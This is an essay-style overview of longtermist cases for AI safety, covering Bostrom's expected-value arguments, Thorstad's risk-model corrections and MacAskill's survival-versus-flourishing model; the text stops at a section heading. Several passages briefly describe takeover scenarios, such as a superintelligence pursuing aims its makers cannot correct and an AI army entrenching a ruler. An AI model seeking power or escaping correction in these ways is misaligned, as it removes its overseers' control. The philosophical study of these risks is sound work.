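# Long-Term Flourishing as a Reason for AI Safety, and Its Critics

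## What it means to frame AI safety around the long-term future

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats both assessing risks, including loss of control, and building systems that people can trust as part of the field.

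Some people justify AI safety work by its effect on the very long-run future. A catastrophe this century could end human history early or fix it on a bad course, and the loss would then include everything that might have come later. This long-term framing has critics even among people who think AI is dangerous, because a person can believe AI could be catastrophic without thinking the far future is a good reason to act on that possibility.

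### The main terms

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) contrasts it with familiar appeals to think ahead about climate change or poverty, which concern the coming decades or perhaps the next century. A longtermist asks whether the right choice today could depend on its effects thousands or millions of years from now.

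Strong longtermism goes further and holds that the long-run future is the most important consideration in our most important decisions. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) is its best-known defence. The paper divides the view into two claims, as Elliott Thornley explains in his *Summary* of it. The first is that far-future effects do most to determine how good an action is, and the second is that they do most to determine what we ought to do. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second because they think morality does not always demand the best available outcome.

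An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify, even if billions of people lived under it. Humanity will inevitably die out at some point because the universe will run down, so Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, treats early extinction as the catastrophe.

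With AI, the worry is usually about superintelligence, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. Such a system might pursue aims that its makers never intended and could no longer correct, or its owners might use it to take power permanently.

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the social harms of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance and labour conditions. It has different intellectual roots from AI safety and largely different people. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences by keyword into safety, ethics or a mixture, and traced who had written with whom. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field. The labels are rougher than this figure suggests, because about half of the authors in the network had used the vocabulary of both fields.

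### From a journal article to governments

The long-term framing began as an argument among philosophers. In 2003 Nick Bostrom argued in an academic journal that the size of the possible future made reducing existential risk more urgent than speeding up technology. From 2005 he directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Cambridge opened a similar centre in 2012. AI laboratories became involved around 2016, when researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which in Roytburg and Miller's account turned the philosophers' concerns into a technical agenda. Funders close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, provided money. The best known was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. MacAskill and his fellow Oxford philosopher Toby Ord coined the word "longtermism"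 around 2017. In 2023 the nations at the AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, commissioned a series of scientific reports. Twenty-nine nations nominated advisers for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). In September 2026, extinction warnings from inside the AI companies contributed to a public dispute over legislation.

A government can take up AI safety without accepting the philosophical argument about the long-term future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* centres on an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed. Even a minister who cares only about the next ten years faces this dilemma.

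### Four claims

*Introduction to longtermism* bases the general case for longtermism on three ideas: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and our actions may predictably affect how their future goes. Applied to AI safety, the case consists of four claims.

1. The future could be vast and good.
2. AI could destroy it or spoil it.
3. Work done today can change the odds.
4. This work therefore outranks other uses of the same money and effort.

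On the first claim, the length of the future is easier to defend than its value. Greaves and MacAskill point out that humanity has more than 200,000 years left if it lasts as long as a typical mammalian species, and that the Earth could stay habitable for about a billion years. But someone who expects the long run to hold more misery than happiness can accept both numbers and see no loss in an early end. So can someone who takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, whereas an impersonal view also counts possible future people. Greaves and MacAskill reply to the pessimist that shaping superintelligence could also prevent a future full of bad lives, which is worth doing even if extinction would be no great loss.

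The second claim is about what machines will be able to do and what will follow. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic, and the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether anyone could recover from a failure. Podcast guests who talk about technology for a living are a narrow sample, and critics from AI ethics may well differ from them over values too. Still, the finding suggests that disputes about extinction from AI are not always about the worth of future generations.

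Yampolskiy's position also shows why the third claim needs separate treatment. He thinks the danger is real but that controlling a superintelligence permanently is impossible. On that view, more research on control can't be the remedy, though a decision not to build the system might be. Greaves and MacAskill are more hopeful, partly because the effects of preventing extinction or influencing a superintelligence would be unlikely to fade. An extinct species stays extinct, and a superintelligence could shape the world for a very long time. This persistence affects how much a success would matter, but not whether a given research project will succeed.

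The fourth claim is comparative, and it depends on the other three claims and on a moral premise. Greaves and MacAskill's premise is that when some actions have far better effects than all the others, require little sacrifice from the person acting and break no serious moral constraint, we should take one of them. A reader might accept all of this and still think that obligations to people alive today come first.

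Claims 2 and 3 would keep most of their strength if the human future were only a century long. Claims 1 and 4 depend on calculations about the far future.

### Expected value

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of winning $50 and no other prize has an expected value of $5.

Thornley describes a case in which a donor's $1 billion, if spent on alignment (the attempt to give AI systems the right values), has a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. That probability is illustrative. The donor could instead help people now, and Thornley puts the best options for doing so at 0.025 lives saved per $100. At that rate, $1 billion would almost certainly save 250,000 people.

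If the catastrophe would kill everyone, and we count only the roughly eight billion people alive today, one hundred-thousandth of that is 80,000 lives. The donor who wants to save the most lives should help people now, which would save about three times as many.

The next step is to count future people. Thornley cautiously estimates a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years, with ten billion lives in each century. A billion years is ten million centuries, so that future would contain 100,000 trillion lives, and 0.1% of that is 100 trillion. A 1-in-100,000 chance of saving them is worth one billion lives in expectation. With future people included, alignment is worth 4,000 times as much as the alternative.

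The second sum uses the same danger from AI and the same chance of averting it as the first, but counts more people. The donor who follows it also has a 99,999 in 100,000 chance of preventing nothing. Philosophers call a willingness to pursue tiny probabilities of enormous value "fanaticism", and Greaves and MacAskill treat it as one of the most pressing objections to their view. They answer that refusing all such bets has implausible consequences of its own, and that the real probabilities may not be so small.

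The second answer implies that if the $1 billion bought a better than 1 in 32,000 or so chance of averting a catastrophe, alignment would save more lives in expectation among people alive today, and the donor wouldn't need to consider the far future. The more likely someone thinks safety work is to avert a catastrophe, the less they need longtermism to justify funding it.

### Three reasons for the same work

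Some people may work on AI safety because a catastrophe would cancel a vast future, and others because of the danger to people alive now. A third reason is to improve the quality of the future if humanity survives. William MacAskill discusses this in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He distinguishes "Surviving", avoiding near-term catastrophe, from "Flourishing", how good the future is if we do avoid it, compared with the best we could achieve. In his view, humanity could survive superintelligence and still miss most of what was possible.

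All three reasons can lead a person to do the same research, but they lead to different answers on questions such as whether to delay a powerful model by a year.

Suppose a company could either release a superintelligent system today, with a 10% chance that it kills everyone, or first spend a year on further safety work that would lower the risk to 9.9%. Someone moved by the lost future would wait. If the future could last a billion years and each year is worth about the same, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point gains a million years in expectation, while the delay loses only one. Even a far smaller reduction would justify waiting.

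Counting only people alive now can reverse the conclusion. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the question from this person-affecting view and counts the deaths that occur during a delay, about 170,000 a day or some 62 million a year. If the system would have prevented those deaths, a year's delay loses up to 62 million lives, while the small reduction in risk saves eight million in expectation. On these numbers the company should release the model. If the year of work cut the risk to 8%, the expected saving would rise to 160 million and the company should wait. Bostrom's own models are more elaborate but follow the same pattern, favouring immediate launch when the risk is low and a delay of months or a few years for most higher risks.

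Bostrom assumes that medical advances from superintelligence could bring death rates down to those of healthy 20-year-olds. Without that assumption, living people would lose very little from a year's delay, and concern for them alone would be a reason for caution.

Someone who cares most about the quality of the future cannot settle the matter from the risk figures. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill favours slowing the fastest phase of AI progress to give decision-makers and institutions time to react. But some ways of slowing down depend on one country or project holding a commanding lead, which he thinks carries a strong risk of autocracy. So it matters who holds the unreleased model during the year. The delay could be worth having, even with no fall in the risk of extinction, if legislators use it to decide who may command such a system, but it could do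 lasting damage if one government uses it to entrench itself.

### Where the main criticisms land

The complaint that the whole subject is speculative applies mainly to claim 2. Critics who complain of this doubt that anyone has good grounds for predicting superintelligence or its behaviour. Some also doubt the population figures behind claim 1 and the idea, in claim 3, that we can foresee what our efforts will do.

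Other critics compare long-term AI safety to a religion, with an apocalypse and a paradise. The most prominent are Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven movements that they treat as one. These critics challenge claims 1 and 2 by asking where those beliefs came from and what needs the beliefs meet.

The distraction argument bears on claim 4. As Roytburg and Miller state it, a focus on improbable but enormous risks draws talent, funding and attention away from harms that marginalised communities already face. A critic can make this argument while granting that AI might one day be catastrophic, because it is about priorities.

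Some critics, including some scholars of existential risk, call the framing undemocratic. They challenge the word "good" in claim 1 by asking who decided what humanity's potential consists of. They challenge "outranks" in claim 4 by asking what entitles a small circle of philosophers, donors and companies to rank that potential above what living people ask for.

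## Nick Bostrom's argument from the size of the future, and David Thorstad's corrections

Most long-term arguments for AI safety still rest on a calculation that is more than twenty years old. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how many possible lives are lost while humanity stays on one planet. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, has about ten trillion (10¹³) stars, and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay in settling the region. If minds could run on computers, the loss rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

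Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than settling space sooner, though his argument may seem to favor speed. His reason was that galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices can shift the date of settlement by only years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

A decade later, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom showed that the argument doesn't depend on space settlement. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of losing them by one-millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

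With computer minds included, Bostrom's lower bound is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He argued that even someone who gave that figure a 1% chance of being right should value cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point as much as a hundred billion times a billion lives. The multiplication gives a figure ten billion times larger. His rule of thumb for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity is "maxipok", which means maximising the probability of an OK outcome, one without an existential catastrophe.

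The calculation depends on premises about the worth of future lives. It also depends on the less obvious premise that averting a catastrophe this century would secure all 10¹⁶ lives, not only those of the few generations before the next catastrophe.

### From lives to dollars

Greaves and MacAskill recast the argument as a comparison of cost-effectiveness. Their benchmark for helping people today is insecticide-treated bed nets against malaria, the source of Thornley's figure of 0.025 lives saved per $100, or about $4,000 per life. They give three estimates of the expected number of future lives: a main estimate of 10²⁴, a low estimate of 10¹⁸, and a restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ that excludes both space settlement and digital minds.

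Greaves and MacAskill's best-supported example is asteroid detection. By 2012 NASA had spent $71 million on the Spaceguard Survey, which tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across. Following Toby Newberry's *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, they assume that the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid would have a 1% chance of ending humanity, and that advance warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. On their low estimate of the number of future lives, each $100 spent on the survey saved 500 lives, at 20 cents a life. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) quotes their estimate for the detection work of the 1980s and 1990s as fourteen cents a life.

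The cost per life saved depends heavily on the estimated number of future people. On the main estimate, $100 saved 500 million lives. On the restricted estimate, it saved 0.05 lives, which is $2,000 per life and only twice as cost-effective as bed nets. Searching for more large asteroids would be less cost-effective because few are left to find, and on the restricted estimate it would cost more than $3 million per life saved.

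Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence on the risk from AI. They note that experts tend to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from superintelligence at 1 to 10%, and they assume at least 0.1% over the coming century. They also assume that $1 billion of careful spending would avert at least 1% of those catastrophes. Multiplying the two assumptions gives the 1-in-100,000 chance in Thornley's example. Even on the restricted estimate, $100 then does as much good as saving 100 lives. The estimates for AI safety are therefore the largest, but they rest on judgement calls, and the estimate with the best evidence is the one for asteroids.

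In a 2019 draft, Greaves and MacAskill wrote that effects within the first hundred or even thousand years act as "little more than tie-breakers". MacAskill has since put more weight on how good the future is than on whether there is one.

### What a safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad, a co-editor of *Essays on Longtermism*, grants that future people's lives count in full and that we should maximise expected value. He disputes the assumption that if humanity survives this century, its long-term future is secure.

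He starts from a model that he takes from Toby Ord. Let v be the value of one century of human life, and r the risk of extinction in each century. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, this one and the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … for ever gives the expected value of the future:

V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth 999 centuries like ours if the risk is 0.1% per century, but only four if the risk is 20%. People worried about existential risk have given estimates close to the higher figure. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

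Suppose an action reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves the risk in later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v for this century plus an expected v(1 − r)/r for all later centuries, for a total of v/r. The value of the action is therefore fr × v/r = fv.

The gain from cutting this century's risk by a given fraction does not depend on r. If r = 20%, a cut of one tenth lowers the risk by two percentage points. Surviving the century is worth 5v, so the gain is 0.02 × 5v = 0.1v. If r = 2%, the same cut lowers the risk by only 0.2 points, but survival is worth 50v, so the gain is again 0.1v. Eliminating this century's risk would be worth exactly v.

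If a century contains ten billion lives, 0.1v is still a billion lives, which is a lot. But a project that cuts the risk by one part in a trillion, the kind of tiny reduction that was supposed to outweigh everything else, is now worth about a hundredth of a life, so helping several people out of poverty may well be better.

### Why higher risk lowers the payoff

Comparing cuts of equal percentage points, instead of equal proportions, further weakens the argument for anyone who thinks the risk is high. A defender might still consider this comparison fairer, since halving a 20% risk is harder than halving a 2% risk. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v when the risk is 20% per century and 0.5v when it is 0.2%, because the expected value of the future for people who survive is a hundred times greater at the lower risk.

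Future centuries may also be better or more populous than ours. *High risk, low reward* considers two cases. If value grows linearly, the Nth century is worth Nv, and the cut is worth fv/r. If value grows quadratically, the Nth century is worth N²v, and the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². For a cut of one tenth in this century's risk, the results are:

| Risk per century | Constant value | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
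|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1v | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 0.1v | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 0.1v | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 0.1v | 500v | about 5,000,000v |

Growth puts most of the value in distant centuries, which humanity is unlikely to reach if the risk is high. The faster the growth, the more value a high risk removes. Even cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in every direction, gives only 60.5v at a risk of 20%.

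Exponential growth would change this result, because at a risk of 20% per century, a future whose value grew by 25% or more every century forever would have infinite expected value. Thorstad rejects the premise that value could keep growing this way. Income per head growing at 2.1% a year would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries, but a person a million times richer than another isn't a million times better off.

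Thorstad also considers an action that reduces risk in every future century, which is far more than any known project could do. If the risk is 20% per century and v is the value of one century, permanently cutting the risk by one tenth is worth five-ninths of v, and permanently cutting it by nine tenths is worth 45v.

People who want more spending on existential risk tend to argue that the danger is high, and sceptics that it is low. In these models, each side's claim about the danger supports the other side's position on spending. Ord had made a similar point in his 2020 book *The Precipice*.

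### Three alleged mistakes

In the 2023 paper, Thorstad applies the same reasoning to published estimates, beginning with Bostrom's 10⁸ lives. He argues that the cut of one-millionth of a percentage point looks small only because it is a cut in cumulative risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole billion years. If the risk per century is r, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ, and a billion years is ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long, the risk must fall to about two in a million per century, roughly a hundred thousand times lower than many longtermists believe it is today.

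Most of that reduction is also beyond our control. One generation that runs a one-in-ten risk takes on about as much risk as a hundred thousand generations limited to one in a million each, and we have no way to make our descendants keep their risk that low.

Ord replied that the donor does not have to cause the later drop in risk. Bostrom's calculation requires only some chance, perhaps one in a million, that risk falls that far for other reasons. Ord thinks the chance is much higher, and cites the nautilus, whose lineage has lasted some 500 million years, as evidence that risks this low occur in nature.

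The logical point is right, but on the Earth-bound figures, a one-in-a-million chance would still shrink Bostrom's hundred million lives to a hundred. The reply works only if the odds are much better or the future is much larger. The nautilus is also an awkward comparison, since the case for high risk today is that humans keep inventing things that could kill them.

A related complaint is that estimates for one danger leave out all the others. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie considered a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by a relative 1%. They assumed that the population would otherwise stay at ten billion for the next million years, and used three models to estimate the biological risk. Thorstad kept their inputs and added a background risk from other dangers. If the total risk per century is r and the biological part is b, a 1% cut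 in b for this century adds 10¹² × 0.01b/r years of life. With Model 3's highest figure for b and a total risk of 20%, the programme adds seven million life-years, at about $35,000 each.

| Model | Biological risk per century | Original cost per life-year | With 20% total risk, permanent cut | With 20% total risk, cut this century only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
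| 2 | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 3 | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Only Model 1's revised cost is still competitive with that, and Greaves and MacAskill leave Model 1 out of their own estimate because Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge its flaws. Governments routinely pay tens of thousands of dollars for a life-year, so some of the revised figures would still justify public spending.

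The correction also depends on the assumed total risk of 20%. If the total risk is 1% and the cut is permanent, Models 2 and 3 give almost exactly their original costs. Ord replies to the table that permanent high risk is the more contentious assumption. Even a 1-in-400 chance of surviving as long as the nautilus would give humanity a longer expected future than the million years Millett and Snyder-Beattie allowed.

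The same adjustment applies to the estimate for AI. With a risk of 20% per century and ten billion lives in each, Thorstad expects about 4 × 10¹⁰ future lives on Earth, compared with 10¹⁴ in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. With his number in their calculation, $100 of AI safety work saves 0.04 lives instead of 100, while $100 spent on bed nets saves 0.025. AI safety still has a slight lead, but a modest change to either of the guesses behind it could erase that lead.

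The last of the three alleged mistakes is to estimate future population by how many people a place could hold, as longtermists often do, rather than how many it is likely to hold, as demographers do. The world's fertility rate has fallen from more than five children per woman in 1965 to about 2.3, and demographers expect the population to peak by 2100 and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66, only twenty to thirty billion more people will ever live, compared with fifty million billion in MacAskill's illustration of the future.

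Thorstad finds a smaller effect of the same kind even if humanity settles the stars. He reworks a model from Tarsney's *Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, in which humanity expands at a tenth of the speed of light. In Tarsney's version, a longtermist project beats a global health project costing the same if extinction risk is below about 1.3% per century. If settlers take a thousand years to fill each planet before moving on, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

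Fertility rates are poor evidence about the year 10,000, and Thorstad allows for this uncertainty. Populations of digital minds could grow differently, particularly if someone programmed them to value expansion. Still, the projections show that anyone relying on 10¹⁶ lives needs to explain why people would choose to have that many descendants.

### The time of perils

Assuming the "time of perils" hypothesis restores most of the value that these corrections remove. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that technological civilisations pass through a dangerous stage, when they have the power to destroy themselves but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. The hypothesis says that humanity is in that stage now, and that existential risk will fall to a permanently low level if we survive it.

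Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.1% in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth again raises the chance of surviving it by two percentage points. If humanity survives this century, it has an 80% chance of surviving the next, and the safe future after that is worth 999v. The cut therefore gains 0.02 × 0.8 × 999v, or just under 16v, from the safe future, plus about 0.04v from the two perilous centuries. Under constant risk, the same action was worth 0.1v.

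The result depends on the dangerous period being short and the later risk being very low. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, *High risk, low reward* puts the value of the cut at 2.8v, and at fifty centuries it is back to 0.1v. If the period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% instead of 0.1%, the value is only 1.6v. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time.

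So the astronomical version of the argument works only if the danger is high now, ends soon and does not return. Thorstad examines three reasons for expecting this and finds none sufficient.

Humanity may grow wiser, as Ord and Sagan hope, but neither explains how ordinary gains in patience or cooperation would make risk many times lower. Even the leaders of a world government would have at most about twenty times more reason to care about extinction than the leaders of a large country have now.

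Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as societies get richer, each extra bit of consumption matters less and safety matters more, so they eventually buy enough safety to drive risk towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available. But the model ties danger to consumption, whereas most pessimists blame technology, and it describes what an ideally rational society would do.

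Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids and volcanoes. Ord puts the combined risk from all such natural threats at one in ten thousand over the next century. But a hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth would probably take over a colony on Mars too.

### Would aligned AI make humanity safe?

The possibility that matters most to the case for AI safety is that AI itself will end the time of perils. Thorstad sets it aside in a footnote because it raises too many questions for one paper. He later wrote, in 2026, about whether AI systems would seek power.

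Bostrom gave reasons for it in 2013. A civilisation that had reached the limits of technology would have few dangerous inventions left to discover, and it would have superintelligent advisers to foresee threats and plan against them. If its members could also act together, they could carry out those plans. AI is also central to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog's reply to Thorstad. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (December 2025) argues that very advanced AI has a real chance of removing the risk of extinction for billions of years. If there is a 10% chance that such safety is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills us first, then Thorstad's corrections reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of about a hundred, which makes little difference to a number like 10⁵².

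If superintelligence arrives this century, the dangerous period could indeed be short. The argument's weak point is that the risk would then have to stay at 0.1% per century or less for a thousand centuries or more. Good advice wouldn't be enough, because people can ignore it. Somebody would need the power to stop every government, company and small group from building something lethal, and would have to keep that power more or less forever. If several rival powers each had an obedient superintelligence, each would also have a very capable weapons designer.

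In the version Thorstad mentions, a single entity takes control of civilisation and manages the risks. But Greaves and MacAskill describe much the same arrangement as a catastrophe. In their example, an authoritarian leader uses an AI police force and an AI army to make rebellion impossible, then hands power to an AI successor with the same goals. Control strong enough to hold extinction risk near zero for a hundred thousand years would also keep a bad ruler in place for that long. An AI that reliably does what its owners want could produce either result, so alignment in that narrow sense would not be enough to provide the safety that the argument depends on. The owners would also have to want the right things, or other people would need a way to correct them.

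Lasting safety is still possible, and even a small chance of it greatly raises the value of reducing risk now. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after two perilous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16,000v. Someone who thought that outcome only 1% likely should still value the cut at about 160v, ten times the earlier example's figure. Averaging over uncertainty favours the longtermist because the very safe futures contain nearly all the value.

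However, a commenter on the post by Bentham's Bulldog observed that the argument once rested only on a dangerous technology and a large future, but now also requires a technology that can remove every other danger. People who do not expect superintelligence have no reason to accept that added premise, and the commenter thought many funders would find the longer argument less attractive. The premise also changes the case for work unrelated to AI. Preventing a pandemic, for example, would have astronomical value mainly because the survivors might build the system that keeps everyone safe.

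Thorstad's models do little to weaken the more modest argument that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today.

### Fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the problem of fanaticism with a choice between saving a thousand lives for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die.

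Correcting the numbers does not solve this problem, because however much a critic reduces the estimated value of the future, a defender can imagine a future that is larger by an even greater factor and point out that its probability isn't zero. Bentham's Bulldog does this in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that a one-in-a-trillion chance that the number of happy minds could double with each added unit of energy is enough to make 10⁵² an underestimate, and that any chance of infinitely many happy minds makes the expected value infinite.

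Another commenter pointed out a problem with that last step. If infinite value remains possible whatever we do, every option has infinite expected value, so the calculation can't rank AI safety above bed nets or doing nothing.

Refusing such gambles also has troubling implications. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a series of bets that begins with a certain, modest benefit. Each later bet offers a slightly lower chance of a far larger prize. Accepting every step leads to the fanatical gamble, so anyone who refuses that gamble must at some step let a minute drop in probability outweigh any increase in the prize. Greaves and MacAskill find this kind of timidity harder to accept than fanaticism, though they say that research on the alternatives has barely begun.

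They also doubt that the probabilities are small enough to be a problem, at least for a whole society. A cyclist who rides 35 miles runs about a one-in-a-million risk of dying, and nobody thinks wearing a helmet is fanatical. The 1-in-100,000 chance that $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe is ten times larger. At the same rate, an individual who gives $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of averting one, and they concede that everyday comparisons are no longer available at about that level.

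The helmet comparison covers only the chance of averting the catastrophe. Nearly all the value also depends on the chance that a vast future would have followed. Greaves and MacAskill's low estimate of 10¹⁸ lives results from a one-in-a-billion credence that humanity fills the solar system. A society that spent $1 billion because of that estimate would have a 1-in-100-trillion chance of averting a catastrophe and thereby securing that future. The Earth-bound version assumes better odds, since in Thornley's example humanity has a 0.1% chance of lasting a billion years. But lasting that long requires a risk per century below one in a million, so even this version assumes a 0.1% chance that the time of perils ends and never returns.

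### Cluelessness

Another objection is that we cannot foresee the long-run effects of our actions, so any expected value we assign to them is made up. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over either the future founder of a world government or the founder's chief opponent, and who has no idea whether the government would be good.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that, for everyday choices, such effects cancel out in expectation because we have no more reason to expect good ones than bad ones. They argue that spending on AI safety is different because it has an intended result. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that the work is as likely to backfire as to succeed.

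Greaves and MacAskill give more attention to a historical case. Someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to benefit the distant future might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without imagining the scientific revolution. We may be missing something just as important. They answer that a sensible person can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of and still act on their best estimate. This is a fair defence of acting under ignorance, but it gives no reason to trust the estimate.

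Their own estimate varies widely with its assumptions. If the expected number of future people were 10¹⁴, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed 0.001% of that chance, then $100 of AI safety work would save 0.001 lives, far fewer than $100 of bed nets would. They call that combination of assumptions unreasonable but admit that this judgement is contentious. Their preferred assumptions give a result 100,000 times higher with the same number of future people.

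Thorstad sees his own corrections as a reason for doubt. If leading estimates left out three considerations that each change the answer greatly, they have probably left out others, and nobody knows whether those would raise or lower the estimates. As a fallback, Greaves and MacAskill suggest funding research into which interventions work, or investing the money until someone finds a good one. Both options avoid betting on a particular project today, but they rely on later generations to use the findings or the money well.

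People sometimes disagree even about whether an intervention would reduce risk or increase it. Greaves and MacAskill's asteroid estimate assumes that people who found a large asteroid heading for Earth would try to deflect it or prepare for the impact. *High risk, low reward* reports that Ord, who takes existential risk very seriously, thinks research into deflecting asteroids is a bad idea, because mining companies and armies would probably use the technology too, and they would be more likely to send an asteroid towards Earth than away from it.

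## William MacAskill's case for a better future, not only a surviving one

Bostrom's and Thorstad's calculations depend on how long the future lasts and how many people live in it, but leave open how good it will be. William MacAskill thinks most of the value at stake depends on how good the future is if we survive. His *Better Futures* (2025) consists of five essays and a supplement, two co-written with Fin Moorhouse and one with Philip Trammell. MacAskill wants people to keep working on survival, and argues that improving the futures in which we survive deserves a similar priority.

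### Survival multiplied by quality

The series rests on a simple model, which Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) sets out in full:

value of the future ≈ S × F

S is the chance that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that all but guarantees a future of nearly zero value. F is the expected level of flourishing, as a share of the best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. Extinction counts as zero on this scale.

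In MacAskill's illustration, which is close to his own views, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 100% and the future's value to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Leaving the risk unchanged but making every surviving future as good as possible would raise the value to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

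The general formula for the ratio is S(1 − F) / F(1 − S), and the result varies greatly with S and F. The first four pairs of values below are Forethought's, and the last two reflect other opinions.

| Survival (S) | Flourishing (F) | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from full flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2 points | 72 points | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 points | 90.25 points | 361 |
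| 99% | 1% | 0.01 points | 98.01 points | 9,801 |
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 points | 45 points | 9 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 points | 8 points | 0.4 |

Flourishing is a larger problem than survival whenever F, the fraction of the possible value that humanity can expect if it survives, is lower than S, its chance of surviving. If S is one half and F is one tenth, the problem of flourishing is nine times as large. But if survival would almost automatically bring a near-best future, preventing catastrophe matters more, so MacAskill has to show that F is low.

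Thorstad's corrections make little difference to this comparison. The model assumes that we cannot change the chance of surviving later centuries, so that chance multiplies both gains equally and cancels out. A future that is likely to end soon would still lower the value of both kinds of work relative to malaria nets.

Nobody can completely solve either problem, though. With MacAskill's inputs, a year of work that removed 1% of the risk of catastrophe would add 0.02 points. A year of work on flourishing would add as much if it closed one part in 3,600 of the gap between the expected future and the best one. The small size of that fraction is no evidence that a year's work would close any of the gap. If the work closed one part in 10,000, preventing catastrophe would do nearly three times as much good.

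Forethought has another reason for thinking that people overrate survival work. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. The average risk is still 20%, and average flourishing is still 10%. But anyone who prevents a catastrophe has a 95% chance of being in the badly run world, and should expect a future only 1.9% as good as the best. Removing all the risk then adds 0.38 percentage points instead of two.

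The opposite could also be true. If very efficient AI algorithms are possible, AI may be both more dangerous and able to create more value, so the futures most in need of saving would be unusually good. Forethought finds the first argument stronger but calls the question debatable.

### Why a great future may be a narrow target

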